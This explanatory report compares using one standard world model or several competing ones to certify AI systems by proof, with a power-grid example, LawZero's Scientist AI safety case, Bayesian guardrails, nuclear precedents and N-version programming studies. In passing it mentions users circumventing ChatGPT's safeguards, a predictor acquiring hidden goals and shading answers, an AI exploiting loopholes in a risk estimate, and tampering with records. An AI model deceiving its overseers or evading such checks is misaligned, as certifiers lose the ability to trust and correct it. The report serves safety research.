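# One standard world model or several competing ones for certifying AI safety

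## What a world model does in certifying an AI system

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for certifying AI systems by mathematical proof instead of relying on tests alone. The proof is about a mathematical description of the world, called a world model, so it applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate. An organisation that wants its AI system approved therefore needs a world model, and a mistake in that model can affect every certificate based on it. One response is to agree on a single standard model and examine it as thoroughly as possible. Another is to keep several models, built and tested separately, in the hope that one will reveal another's mistakes. Hardly anyone has studied this choice for AI, but software engineers, bank supervisors, aviation authorities and insurers have faced versions of it.

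### Three components and a power grid

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) named the approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. They object that testing finds failures without showing that none remain. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before release, but users got round its safety precautions within a day. They point to bridge engineering instead. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

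Suppose an AI system runs a national power grid and decides every five minutes how much each power station produces and which lines carry the load. To certify it the way Dalrymple and colleagues propose, someone has to supply three things.

The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. For the grid, it might require the yearly probability of a blackout reaching more than 100,000 homes to stay below one in 1,000. The world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, including how lines heat up, how generators respond, how demand changes, and how often storms break equipment. Given a state of the grid and a command, it returns the possible results with their probabilities. The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the AI system meets the specification according to the world model. It produces a certificate that other parties can check.

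Without a world model, a verifier can only check relations between the AI system's inputs and outputs, for example that it never orders a power line to carry more than its rated load. It cannot check outcomes, such as whether a hospital loses power. Some parts of the world are hard to predict exactly, especially human behaviour. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the model list a set of possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and that the verifier check the specification against every one. A grid model could treat sudden swings in household demand this way. The AI system would then have to be more cautious, because it must be safe even under behaviour that nobody will ever show.

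Finding a proof may be very hard, but a few hundred lines of human-written code can check one. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the British research programme of that name, Ammann expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them as AI takes over the search for proofs. If the model of the power grid is faulty, the grid can still fail even when the proof about the model is valid.

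The framework does not settle how many world models there should be. Definition 3.1 in Dalrymple and colleagues' paper calls for a single world model, a set of them, or a distribution, which means many candidate models, each weighted by how plausible it is. The definition requires that the specification encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, that the verifier give a quantitative guarantee, and that the model cover all future effects relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible. It sets no condition on who builds the models. A set could be ten variants from one laboratory or ten models from ten rival companies, though the variants would probably share more assumptions.

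### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues place ways of making a world model on a scale from 0 to 5 by how much safety each would give if it worked. The grid examples in the table were added here to illustrate their definitions.

| Level | World model | What it might mean for the grid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the AI system's design | A controller trained on operating records, with no written account of how the grid responds |
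| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that imitates the grid's recorded behaviour |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which people test by checking whether it gives enough credence to specific human-made models | A learned system that proposes many accounts of the grid and should rate the textbook equations highly |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Engineers have gone through every equation and failure rate |
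| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law | A grid model derived from electromagnetism and mechanics |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world | A proof that the controller never issues a command outside a fixed list |

Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. Nobody has stated the assumptions at Level 0, while the guarantee at Level 5 needs no assumptions and so can cover only properties that hold whatever the world is like.

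The world model for one AI system can combine parts at different levels. Physics might support a Level 4 model of transformers and cables, while the model of electricity traders' behaviour might be much weaker. Engineers have already written adequate models by hand for systems whose surroundings they know or control, such as aircraft controllers. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that hand-written models can be accurate enough for the economy or an ecosystem, and they expect machine learning to do much of the modelling there.

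The choice between one model and several probably matters most at Levels 1 to 3 of the scale. Builders at those levels choose the data, the variables and the simplifications, so their models and their mistakes can differ a good deal. Two competent teams working at Level 4 have less to disagree about because they start from the same physical laws, although they still need facts that physics does not supply, such as the state of a particular grid on a particular day.

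### What an error does to the guarantee

One objection is that the world is too complicated for any model to be accurate enough. Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the model should represent its own uncertainty, so that a less certain model gives a weaker guarantee. They add that an AI system able to carry out elaborate harmful plans reliably would itself show that accurate prediction is possible. But a dangerous AI system might predict the world well while the people certifying it have no such model. They also argue, more convincingly, that every approach to safety rests on beliefs about the world, and that building a world model at least means writing those beliefs down where others can dispute them.

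They also give a simple formula for how much errors in the world model can weaken the guarantee. Suppose the specification covers n steps, and the world model is wrong with probability at most e at each step. If a verifier proves that the AI system satisfies the specification according to the model, then the system satisfies it in the real world with probability at least (1 − e)^n. This is because the proof can fail to hold in the real world only if the model is wrong at some step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − e, at both of the first two steps with probability at least (1 − e) × (1 − e), and so on for n steps.

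A controller that acts every five minutes takes 288 steps a day and 105,120 a year, which gives these minimum probabilities of staying within the specification:

| Chance of model error per step | One day | One week | One year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.2% | 81.7% | below 0.01% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.7% | 98.0% | 35.0% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.97% | 99.8% | 90.0% |

To reach 99.9% over a year, the model could be wrong at no more than about one step in 105 million. These percentages are lower limits, and the true record could be far better, since many errors in a model do no harm. But a certifier who wants a strong yearly guarantee from this formula needs the model to be more accurate than any ordinary amount of testing could show.

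The value of e has to come from validation, not from the verifier. Validation means testing whether the world model matches reality well enough for its use. The multiplication also assumes that e holds at each step, given that the model has been right so far, but real errors may come in clumps. A power grid model that leaves out the possibility that one storm takes down two lines can be right for months and then wrong for a whole afternoon, and records from the calm months are poor evidence about that afternoon.

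When an AI system searches for good actions inside the model, the search can favour actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the safety of learned models. An error rate measured in ordinary operation would then understate the model's error on the actions the system picks. They conclude more broadly that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety.

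Dalrymple and colleagues propose that monitors compare the grid with the model's predictions during operation and hand control to a simpler backup system when the two diverge. They also propose that a certificate could expire after a day or a week unless the AI system passes verification again. A shorter term makes n smaller, but a year of daily certificates from an unchanged model compounds to the same 90% as one yearly certificate. Shorter terms help when somebody uses the observations made between certificates to correct the model.

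The formula covers one certificate at a time. If forty grid operators rely on the same world model with an error rate of one in a million, each has at least a 90% chance of a safe year. The formula doesn't show how many would fail together, and all forty certificates would omit any hazard missing from the shared model.

### Scientist AI as a source of world models

The most developed proposal for a general-purpose system for making such predictions comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, a nonprofit where he is scientific director. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would combine a world model that generates theories to explain the data with an inference machine that answers questions by averaging over those theories.

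The averaging follows Bayes' rule. Each theory gets a weight proportional to how well it predicts the observed data, multiplied by a prior that favours short theories, halving with every extra bit of description. Suppose two theories of the grid carry equal weight, and a proposed switching operation has a 20% chance of causing a blackout under one and no chance under the other. The average risk is 10%, so a guardrail with a 1% limit would block the operation. A system that picked only one theory might report no risk. The weighted theories form a distribution over world models, as in Definition 3.1. Dalrymple and colleagues put the learned Bayesian approach at Level 2, or at Level 4 if the model passes further checks. All the theories would still come from one organisation's data and training method.

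In July 2026 LawZero published a formal safety case for the predictor at the centre of this design. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address the worry that a system trained only to predict might acquire hidden goals and shade its answers to serve them. Their training method marks the difference between "someone claimed X" and "X is true", and it never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. They call a predictor dangerous if deploying it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set threshold. Their central theorem bounds the probability that training produces one:

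P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error before training starts. C is the most that training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated false answers, which random variation rarely produces. The case for a small C is that nothing in training steers predictors towards that pattern. Both arguments are about a design. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement released with the paper, mentions experiments to test the assumptions.

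For certification, the safety case's exclusions matter as much as the theorem. The safety case leaves out deliberate misuse and errors caused by too little data or computation. It measures danger by the predictor's ideal target, the probabilities that follow from its data and prior, but does not settle whether those probabilities reflect the relevant hazards. It also covers only a single predictor and leaves the interaction of several to future work. Even a complete success would therefore show that the supplier's model is very unlikely to deceive anyone about the grid, but not whether the model is right about the grid, which is what e measures in the formula above.

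The system is unfinished. *The Scientist AI*, LawZero's non-technical overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, describes a full causal world model as an ultimate goal and the work as under way.

### Who supplies the model, and how many there are

Certification of this kind involves four roles. A provider builds and maintains a world model. A developer seeks certification for an AI system. A validator tests whether the world model matches reality well enough for the intended use. A certifier decides whether the evidence is good enough for approval. The verifier is a procedure that any of the four might run.

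One organisation can hold several roles, with some loss of assurance. For example, a developer might build the world model for its own AI system. Wang and colleagues note that the value of evaluating a system with a model depends on whether the evaluator is independent enough of the system. If both learned from the same data, the evaluator may miss the same things the system does.

The roles can fit together in at least four ways. To compare them, suppose that three providers have each modelled the grid and that the limit on the probability of a major blackout is one in 1,000 per year. With the AI system in control, the probability is one in 10,000 under models A and B and one in 200 under model C.

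- Under a mandated reference model, every developer must use the same one. If the certifier has chosen A, the AI system passes and nobody need ever run C.
- Under developer's choice, several approved models exist and the developer picks one. The developer has every reason to pick A or B.
- Under joint consultation, the developer must submit results from all three. The certifier then needs an acceptance rule. "All must pass" means refusal, while a majority vote means approval.
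- Under a common standard, the providers keep separate models but build them to shared definitions, formats and tests. The certifier can then trace why C disagrees. A standard still needs a rule about which models count, so it has to come with developer's choice or joint consultation.

Consulting world models jointly is appealing because of a calculation that Dalrymple and colleagues borrow from safety engineering. If two redundant components each fail at most once in n uses, and their failures are independent, they fail together at most once in n² uses. Under the same assumption, two world models that each overlook one dangerous command in 1,000 would both overlook only one in a million. Independence is a large assumption, because separately built models can share errors.

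### Where certification stands

No frontier AI system appears to hold a certificate of this kind. Ammann's thesis and LawZero's safety case report none, and the safety case gives requirements for preparing the training data but no finished algorithm for doing it. The closest achievements are in conventional software. In HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified components withstood sustained attack by testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter.

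The main public attempt to go further has changed course. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) published its original plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024, with Dalrymple as programme director. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through a verifying "gatekeeper". In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why the agency had stopped selecting a team to develop specialised machine learning for the programme. Frontier models had improved faster than expected, and many of the necessary abilities now seemed likely to arrive without ARIA's money. The agency moved the £18 million set aside for that team into tools for modelling and proof, including a common substrate for combining different modelling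 languages.

Ammann's thesis adds a political reason, which is that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. Energy systems are still planned for later, and the programme ends in late 2027. ARIA is spending more on tools for building world models, so the change doesn't count against the technique. It does make a single worldwide reference model harder to imagine soon, because nobody is close to having the authority to impose one. Regulators in particular countries and industries are more likely to certify systems. The first problem they would face, which Ammann lists as unsolved, is how to accept a vendor's safety case when they did not produce the verification themselves.

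## The case for one reference model

The argument for a single reference model starts with how certifiers should use their time. Few people can judge whether a world model is accurate, and those who can must learn a model before they can find its errors.

### Dividing a fixed amount of review

Suppose a certifier can pay for three units of review effort, where one unit might be a year's work by a small team. Reviewers need 0.4 units to learn a model. After t further units of work, the chance that they have missed a given defect is exp(−t), which is 37% after one unit and 14% after two.

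With one model, the reviewers spend 0.4 of their 3 units learning it and 2.6 examining it, and they miss a given defect with probability exp(−2.6), about 7%. With three models, the reviewers of each have one unit and spend 0.4 of it learning the model, which leaves 0.6 for examining it. They miss a given defect with probability exp(−0.6), about 55%, and a developer who uses only that model faces this probability. If all three models contain the same defect, all three reviews miss it with probability exp(−1.8), about 17%.

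A shared defect is therefore 2.2 times as likely to survive when the certifier divides the effort among three models. The ratio is the same for any budget because the two extra models always require another 0.8 units of learning. The certifier would need nine units to examine all three models as thoroughly as the single model.

The example assumes that all defects are equally easy to find, that the three reviews succeed or fail independently, and that knowing one model doesn't help with the next. It also leaves out the main benefit of having several models, which is comparing their predictions. Suppose comparison exposes nine in ten of the unshared defects that the reviewers missed. About 5.5% of unshared defects would then remain, along with 17% of shared ones. Three models would leave a smaller share of defects than the single model's 7% only if they share less than 18% of their defects.

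Studies of software review support the idea that reviewers need time to learn unfamiliar material, although they don't give a figure for how much. Wurzel Gonçalves (2025), in *Code Review Comprehension*, watched ten experienced reviewers carry out 25 reviews. They typically began by building context, and understanding the code was their main difficulty. *Not One to Rule Them All* (2025) cites a survey in which developers reported spending longer on files they didn't know. A reviewer of a world model has more to learn, because judging a model of the grid requires knowing the grid as well as the code.

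Nuclear regulators have faced this problem on a large scale. In *Nuclear Power Plant Standardization* (1987), the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) made it policy to encourage standard designs. It said that experience was hard to transfer between "one-of-a-kind" reactors, and it expected both the industry and its own staff to understand standard designs more thoroughly. Once the NRC had certified a design, later applicants could refer to it, and the staff would not review the certified parts again. NRC staff took 42 months to review NuScale's small reactor design, finishing in August 2020. The first phase included 115,000 hours of work, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, or about 58 years for one person. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC looks to leverage previous approvals for large LWRs* (2026) reports that the NRC is still looking for similar savings.

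Dalrymple and colleagues expect a similar saving for AI. Developers can reuse specifications and verification methods across many AI systems, but they have to pay for a full set of tests again with every new system. The saving is probably smaller than for reactors, because a certified reactor design can stay fixed for years, while a model of the grid must be revalidated whenever the grid changes.

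### Certificates that refer to different states

Because a certificate holds only for the world model behind it, certificates from different models are hard to compare. If one controller has a blackout risk of 1 in 10,000 under one provider's model and another has a risk of 1 in 5,000 under a rival's, nobody can tell whether the first controller is safer or its model gives lower risk estimates. A shared model removes that doubt, but its ranking of the controllers is reliable only if its errors affect both about equally.

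Moving a certificate from one model to another is harder than converting units. For example, two small models might describe the same power line. The load model has three states, Low, High and Over, based on how much of its rated load the line carries. The temperature model's states are Cool (below 60 °C), Warm (60 to 90 °C) and Hot (above 90 °C, when the line sags towards the trees). Because wind and sunshine also affect the temperature, the states do not match one to one.

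| State in the load model | Share of rated load | Possible states in the temperature model |
|---|---|---|
| Low | below 70% | Cool, Warm |
| High | 70% to 100% | Cool, Warm, Hot |
| Over | above 100% | Cool, Warm, Hot |

Suppose a verifier proves in the load model that a controller never lets the line reach Over. The controller may still let it reach High, and on a windless summer day a line in High can be Hot. The certificate therefore does not show that the line stays out of the trees. Nor does a certificate of "never Hot" from the temperature model show that the line never reaches Over, because a cold wind can keep an overloaded line below 90 °C.

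A stronger certificate, showing that the controller never leaves Low, would also show that the line is never Hot, provided that the table is right. Someone has to prove that the table is right at the start and stays right after every step. Whenever the temperature model allows a change, the load model must allow a matching change that ends in a corresponding state. Computer scientists call such a link a simulation relation. *Secure System Virtualization* (2020), a work on proving that software keeps memory areas separate, describes the standard proof, which advances both models in parallel and shows that their states still correspond. It adds that a proof in one direction does not establish the other. If the models contain probabilities, the proof must also show that the load model never understates the chance of harm in the temperature model. Level 4 world models need a link of this kind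 to the laws of physics.

These proofs used to be long, tedious manual work, as *A theory of normed simulations* noted in 2000. They can take little computation when the two models are closely related. *Certifying Phase Abstraction* (2024) checks a certificate for a simplified hardware circuit with six queries to an automatic logic solver, three of which confirm the link to the original circuit. That method uses the parts the two circuits share, and grid models from rival companies may share few. AI can speed up the search for a translation, but "never Hot" does not follow from "never Over", so no prover can derive it.

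The difficulty grows when an operator combines certified components. Suppose one company's controller is certified in the load model to keep every line from reaching Over, and another company's fire-prevention system is certified in the temperature model on the assumption that no line is Hot. Both certificates are valid, but the operator has no proof that the two products are safe together. In a shared model, the first company could prove exactly what the second assumes. Dalrymple and colleagues count on this kind of reasoning to make large proofs manageable, by splitting a system into parts with agreed conditions between them. Separate models would need translations between them, up to six for three models (one in each direction for each pair) and up to 90 for ten. A common modelling language would make the translations easier to write, but someone would still have to prove them correct.

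### One version to correct

Suppose a storm takes down two power lines together, and investigators find that the world model treated the failures as unrelated. If forty grid operators rely on version 4.2 of a reference model, its provider corrects the model, finds every certificate that names version 4.2, and reruns the verifier. If the operators use three providers' models, each provider must first work out whether its own model contains the same mistake, perhaps in a different form. A provider might also never hear of the incident.

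Like the single provider here, the NRC planned to apply each change in a certified reactor design to every plant that used the design, with limited exceptions. Better tools could bring some of this benefit to a system with several models. Ammann wants ARIA's software to store certificates alongside the models they depend on and keep a history of every change. People would still have to decide whether an error in one model has a counterpart in another.

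The NRC conceded that a problem in a standard design could affect many reactors, but judged the safety benefits to be greater. France later had such a problem. The power company EDF found cracks in safety pipes at the Civaux 1 reactor. Because the designs were similar, EDF knew to check other reactors of the same series, and it found similar faults at Civaux 2 and Chooz B2. A routine inspection also found cracking at Penly 1, which belongs to another series. World Nuclear News' *French regulator gives update on corrosion issue* reports that at one point in 2022 twelve reactors were out of service for investigation or repair.

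The French nuclear regulator, ASN, had warned since 2013 that the country needed enough spare electricity supply to cope with such an event. A reference model similarly needs a plan for when the certifier withdraws it. A provider can distribute corrected software much faster than EDF could replace pipes, but all forty operators might lose their certificates at once and need backup controllers until the verifier has finished.

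Responsibility is clearer with one model, because the provider answers for the model and the developer answers for the AI system. With several approved models, a developer whose controller causes a blackout can say that the controller passed under an approved model, while that model's provider can say that the developer should have consulted the others. Mandating one model creates different problems, because the certifier has to admit its own mistake if the model it imposed turns out to be wrong, and developers have a fixed target to optimise against.

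A certifier could also start with several models and choose one later. By 2000, China had built three nuclear power units and was building eight more, with vendors from China, France, Canada and Russia. *Standardization, Diversity and Learning*, a study of the country's nuclear programme, suggests that such variety could be a sensible experiment before settling on one design, provided somebody collects the lessons. World models for certifying AI are at an earlier stage than reactors were, which is a good reason to delay mandating a single one.

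### Many hypotheses inside one model

Supporters of a reference model answer the fear of a shared error by arguing that a single model can hold many hypotheses, as Scientist AI would. The verifier can then rely on whichever plausible hypothesis predicts the most harm instead of averaging them. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people when one unknown member has the correct theory. A majority vote goes wrong if that member is in the minority. The committee's highest estimate of harm can't be lower than the correct member's, so a decision based on it errs only on the side of caution.

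Some hypotheses fit the data so badly that they deserve no say. One version of the method therefore ranks the hypotheses by their weight after seeing the data and works down the list. It keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything above it. It then reports the highest probability of harm among those it has kept. Suppose a model has three hypotheses about a switching operation on the grid:

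| Hypothesis | Weight after seeing the data | Chance of a blackout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0% |
| 2 | 9% | 5% |
| 3 | 1% | 50% |

The weighted average is 0.95%, so a guardrail that averaged across the hypotheses would allow the operation under a 1% limit. With α at 5%, the method keeps the first two hypotheses, returns 5% and blocks the operation. With α at 0.5%, it keeps all three and returns 50%.

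Bengio and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reported figure never falls below the true probability of harm. This holds if α is smaller than δ times the weight that the true hypothesis had before any data came in. If that weight was one in 1,000 and the certifier wants 95% confidence, α must be below one in 20,000. With α that small, the method keeps hypotheses that the data have almost ruled out, and some of them will predict harm from safe actions.

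The experiment shows the same difficulty. A simulated agent chose repeatedly among ten options, and any reward above a set level caused an explosion that ended the run. With a very small α, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely exploded but earned little reward. With α close to 1, the guardrail rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. For values in between, the guardrail did about as well as simple averaging. The true hypothesis was always among the 1,024 candidates, and no provider could guarantee that for a power grid.

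The proof fails if the true hypothesis is missing. In the simplest case, where the observations are independent draws from one unchanging process, the weight settles on the hypotheses that are closest to the truth overall. Those hypotheses can still be badly wrong about rare events. Suppose two lines fail together in one storm out of 5,000, but every hypothesis in the model treats their failures as independent. The most pessimistic hypothesis gives each line a 1 in 300 chance of failing, which implies a 1 in 90,000 chance that both fail. This understates the danger by a factor of 18, and adding a thousand more hypotheses that assume independence would not help.

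As with Scientist AI, all the hypotheses share one set of data, one prior and one training process. Records that omit severe storms would bias all of them, as would a prior that gives no weight to linked failures. The provider would probably also train a neural network to estimate the weights, and a fault in that network could distort the whole ranking. Bengio and colleagues list such estimation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an AI system learns to exploit loopholes in the risk estimate.

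The method offers some protection against bad records. Suppose one hypothesis predicts when harm occurs and another predicts when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both fit the data equally well, and the method keeps both if α is small enough. The guardrail can then block an action that would tamper with the records, because tampering can count as harm under the first hypothesis.

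A model can also mark where it has little data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse robot that trained in the main corridor and finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its model predicts a safe trip because its data don't include the forklifts there, so the verifier should treat the route as uncertified. This helps with unfamiliar places, but less with a familiar line that has not yet had its worst storm.

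The provider of a reference model could also include rival organisations' models among its hypotheses. It would have to translate them into a common set of states and give each a fair starting weight. This would be close to consulting several models jointly, and its protection would come from the separate teams and data behind the hypotheses.

### Cheap models and expensive validation

AI has weakened another argument for a single model, which is that building a second one is expensive. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenWorld, a tool that lets a language model write a small world model as a program within minutes. The tool accepts a program if it runs without breaking rules that the user has declared. A second AI can also criticise the program first.

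The researchers tested the tool on three simple worlds whose rules they had written themselves. The accepted programs matched those rules exactly in all 24 test runs of 20 steps. When a weaker language model wrote the programs, the same checks accepted every one, although none got all the rules right. The researchers could see these errors because they knew the true rules. Validators of a power grid model have no such rules to check against, so they have to rely on measurements, experiments and expert judgement.

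AI may also reduce the resources that review requires. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that human review of software, which it estimates takes 10–15% of developers' working hours in large organisations, is no longer worth the time now that AI agents can inspect every change at once. AI review still takes compute. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026), a study of 465 code changes written by AI agents, found that code quality predicts how much text an AI reviewer has to process. Both works are about software, where a reviewer can often find a defect in the code itself, but a world model with no programming errors can still be wrong about the grid it describes.

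The review example would change considerably if learning used less of the budget. The table keeps the budget at three units and the assumption that comparison exposes nine in ten of the unshared defects that reviewers miss.

| Effort to learn each model | Defects surviving with one model | Shared defects surviving with three | Unshared defects surviving with three | Three models do better if they share less than |
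|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 units | 7.4% | 16.5% | 5.5% | 18% of defects |
| 0.1 units | 5.5% | 6.7% | 4.1% | 54% of defects |
| None | 5.0% | 5.0% | 3.7% | 100% of defects |

Some validation work does not grow with the number of models. Records of one storm can test three models just as well as one, and so can a planned outage on a live grid. Each added model does require more expert time, but AI reviewers might replace that. If they do, the review budget becomes a weak reason for having only one model, unless separately built models turn out to share most of their defects.

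## Why separately built models share errors

In the review example, three world models left fewer defects than one only if they shared few defects. Nobody seems to have measured how many defects separately built world models share, but software engineers have measured this for programs. Since the 1970s, some have recommended N-version programming, in which separate teams each write a version of a critical program and a computer takes the majority answer. Early supporters expected the versions to fail independently because the teams worked separately. In experiments, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a short calculation shows why.

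### Hard cases

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) starts from the fact that some cases are harder than others. Of all the programs that a competent team might write to meet the same requirements, a share t(x) would fail on case x, so t(x) is also the chance that a program picked at random from them gets x wrong. For a world model of the power grid, x would be a state of the grid together with a command, and a failure would be a prediction wrong enough to change the safety verdict.

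Now pick two versions at random, without letting one choice affect the other. On a given case x, each fails with probability t(x), so both fail with probability t(x)². Nobody knows in advance which case will come up, so the overall chance of a joint failure is the average of t² over all cases, written E[t²]. The average chance that a single version fails is E[t]. The variance of t, which measures how much difficulty differs from case to case, is by definition E[t²] − (E[t])². Rearranging gives:

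P(both fail) = E[t²] = (E[t])² + Var(t)

The term (E[t])² is what the joint failure rate would be if failures were independent. The variance can't be negative and is zero only if every case is equally hard. So whenever some cases are harder than others, even teams that never communicate will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose 1% of cases are hard, with t = 0.5, and the rest are easy, with t = 0.0001. A single version fails on about 0.51% of cases. If versions failed independently, two would both fail on a fraction 0.0051 × 0.0051, or 0.000026, of cases. The actual joint failure rate is about 0.0025, nearly 100 times as high, and almost all of it comes from the hard cases (0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5). If one version has failed, the case is almost certainly hard, and the other version has about a 49% chance of failing too.

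The same arithmetic changes the one-in-a-million figure given earlier for two world models that each overlook one dangerous command in 1,000. If all the oversights fall on the same 0.2% of dangerous commands, and half of all teams overlook each of those, the two models share an oversight on one dangerous command in 2,000.

Adding versions to a majority vote reduces failures less than it would if the versions failed independently. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, a single version fails in 2 of every 10,000 cases on average, and the vote must fail less than once in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but the example requires seventeen. On a case that most versions would get wrong, adding versions makes the vote more likely to fail. If 60% of possible versions fail on a case, a vote among three fails 65% of the time and a vote among five fails 68% of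 the time. Eckhardt and Lee chose these values without data on how difficult real cases are, so the examples illustrate the effect but don't measure it.

The formula also describes an average over all the pairs that teams might have produced, but a certifier has a particular pair, which can be much better or worse than average. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with four possible programs. Two fail on exactly the same inputs, while another fails only where the rest succeed. A certifier could therefore get a pair that always fails together or a pair that never does.

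### Different methods

Teams that use different methods may find different cases hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, extended the calculation to cover this. Let tA(x) be the chance that a version built by method A fails on case x, and tB(x) the chance for method B. Then:

P(both fail) = E[tA] × E[tB] + Cov(tA, tB)

The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. It is negative if each method tends to do well where the other does badly, and two versions then fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. If A and B are the same method, the covariance is the variance in Eckhardt and Lee's formula.

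For the power grid, method A might simulate the physics of cables and generators, while method B learns from operating records. B would struggle with storms worse than any on record, and A might struggle with the behaviour of electricity traders. Suppose each method finds 1% of cases hard, with the same values of t as before. The benefit of using both depends on how many of the hard cases are the same:

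| Share of A's hard cases that are also hard for B | Chance that both fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.0025 | 96 times as high |
| Half | 0.00125 | 48 times as high |
| One in ten | 0.00025 | 10 times as high |
| One in 100 | 0.000026 | The same |
| None | 0.000001 | 26 times lower |

Even when two methods share only a tenth of their hard cases, models built by them fail together ten times as often as they would if their failures were independent. But they fail together only a tenth as often as two models built by the same method, so using different methods is well worth it.

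Littlewood and colleagues see no way to justify assuming negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found it in data from an experiment in which researchers planted errors in programs, but they needed 13 programs of one kind and 29 of the other to detect it. No certifier will have 42 world models of the same grid. Littlewood and colleagues also say that a very different method can still be a poor choice for pairing if it is much less reliable, because it may fail often even on the cases that are easier for it.

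### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Working separately, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that reads simulated radar points and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each run produced 241 yes-or-no results, and the run counted as a failure if any of them was wrong.

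A version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Each version had a different set of tests, so that testing would not remove the same mistakes from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on the same million random cases and compared the results with those of a "gold" program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. If their failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together in about 126 cases, but this happened in 1,255. In two cases, eight programs failed. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved students from both universities, so a common teacher could not have caused them.

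Many of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give a different answer because computers round numbers. More than one student tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. One program with this mistake failed 231 times. Another failed 37 times, each time on a case where the first also failed.

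Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who had helped develop N-version programming, and several of his former students objected to the experiment. They said that it measured a casual classroom process, that 200 tests were too few, and that the program was too small to allow diversity. They also said their own experiments, with stricter development rules, had found few identical faults.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered each point:

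- UCLA's programmers were students too. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a participant with more than ten years of professional experience had made mistakes that coincided with those of a student who had none.
- The 200 tests came on top of the students' own testing. The average version failed on 0.07% of cases, a lower rate than in any UCLA experiment that had published one.
- UCLA's 64-page specification was longer than their own six pages largely because it prescribed algorithms and intermediate results, which left programmers less freedom to differ. By industrial standards both programs were small.
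- UCLA had counted identical faults, but faults that look unrelated can make programs fail on the same case. A NASA experiment with 20 versions, developed much as UCLA recommended, did test for independence and also rejected it.

The reply is convincing about independence, although none of these experiments involved a large program. It also corrects the common misreading that Knight and Leveson claimed several versions are useless. When they combined their programs in threes and took the majority answer, the average failure rate fell from 0.07% to 0.004%, a factor of about 17. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, puts the improvement at a factor of about 13 in a later flight-control experiment and only four in NASA's, although Knight and Leveson's own figures for the NASA experiment imply a factor of 30.

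### Versions written by AI

Writing 27 programs took 27 people in 1984, but AI can now do it cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using AI coding agents, which are language models equipped with tools to write, run and correct code. They combined five toolsets, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs from the original specification. Of these, 48 passed the 200 entry tests, and 27 of those never failed in a million cases.

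If the versions failed independently, two or more would be expected to fail together in 115 cases. They did so in 429, which is 3.7 times as many, compared with ten times for the students. The lower ratio doesn't show that AI agents make more independent mistakes, because one very bad version failed 10,469 times, which raises the number of joint failures expected by chance. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, five joint failures would be expected by chance, and there were 419.

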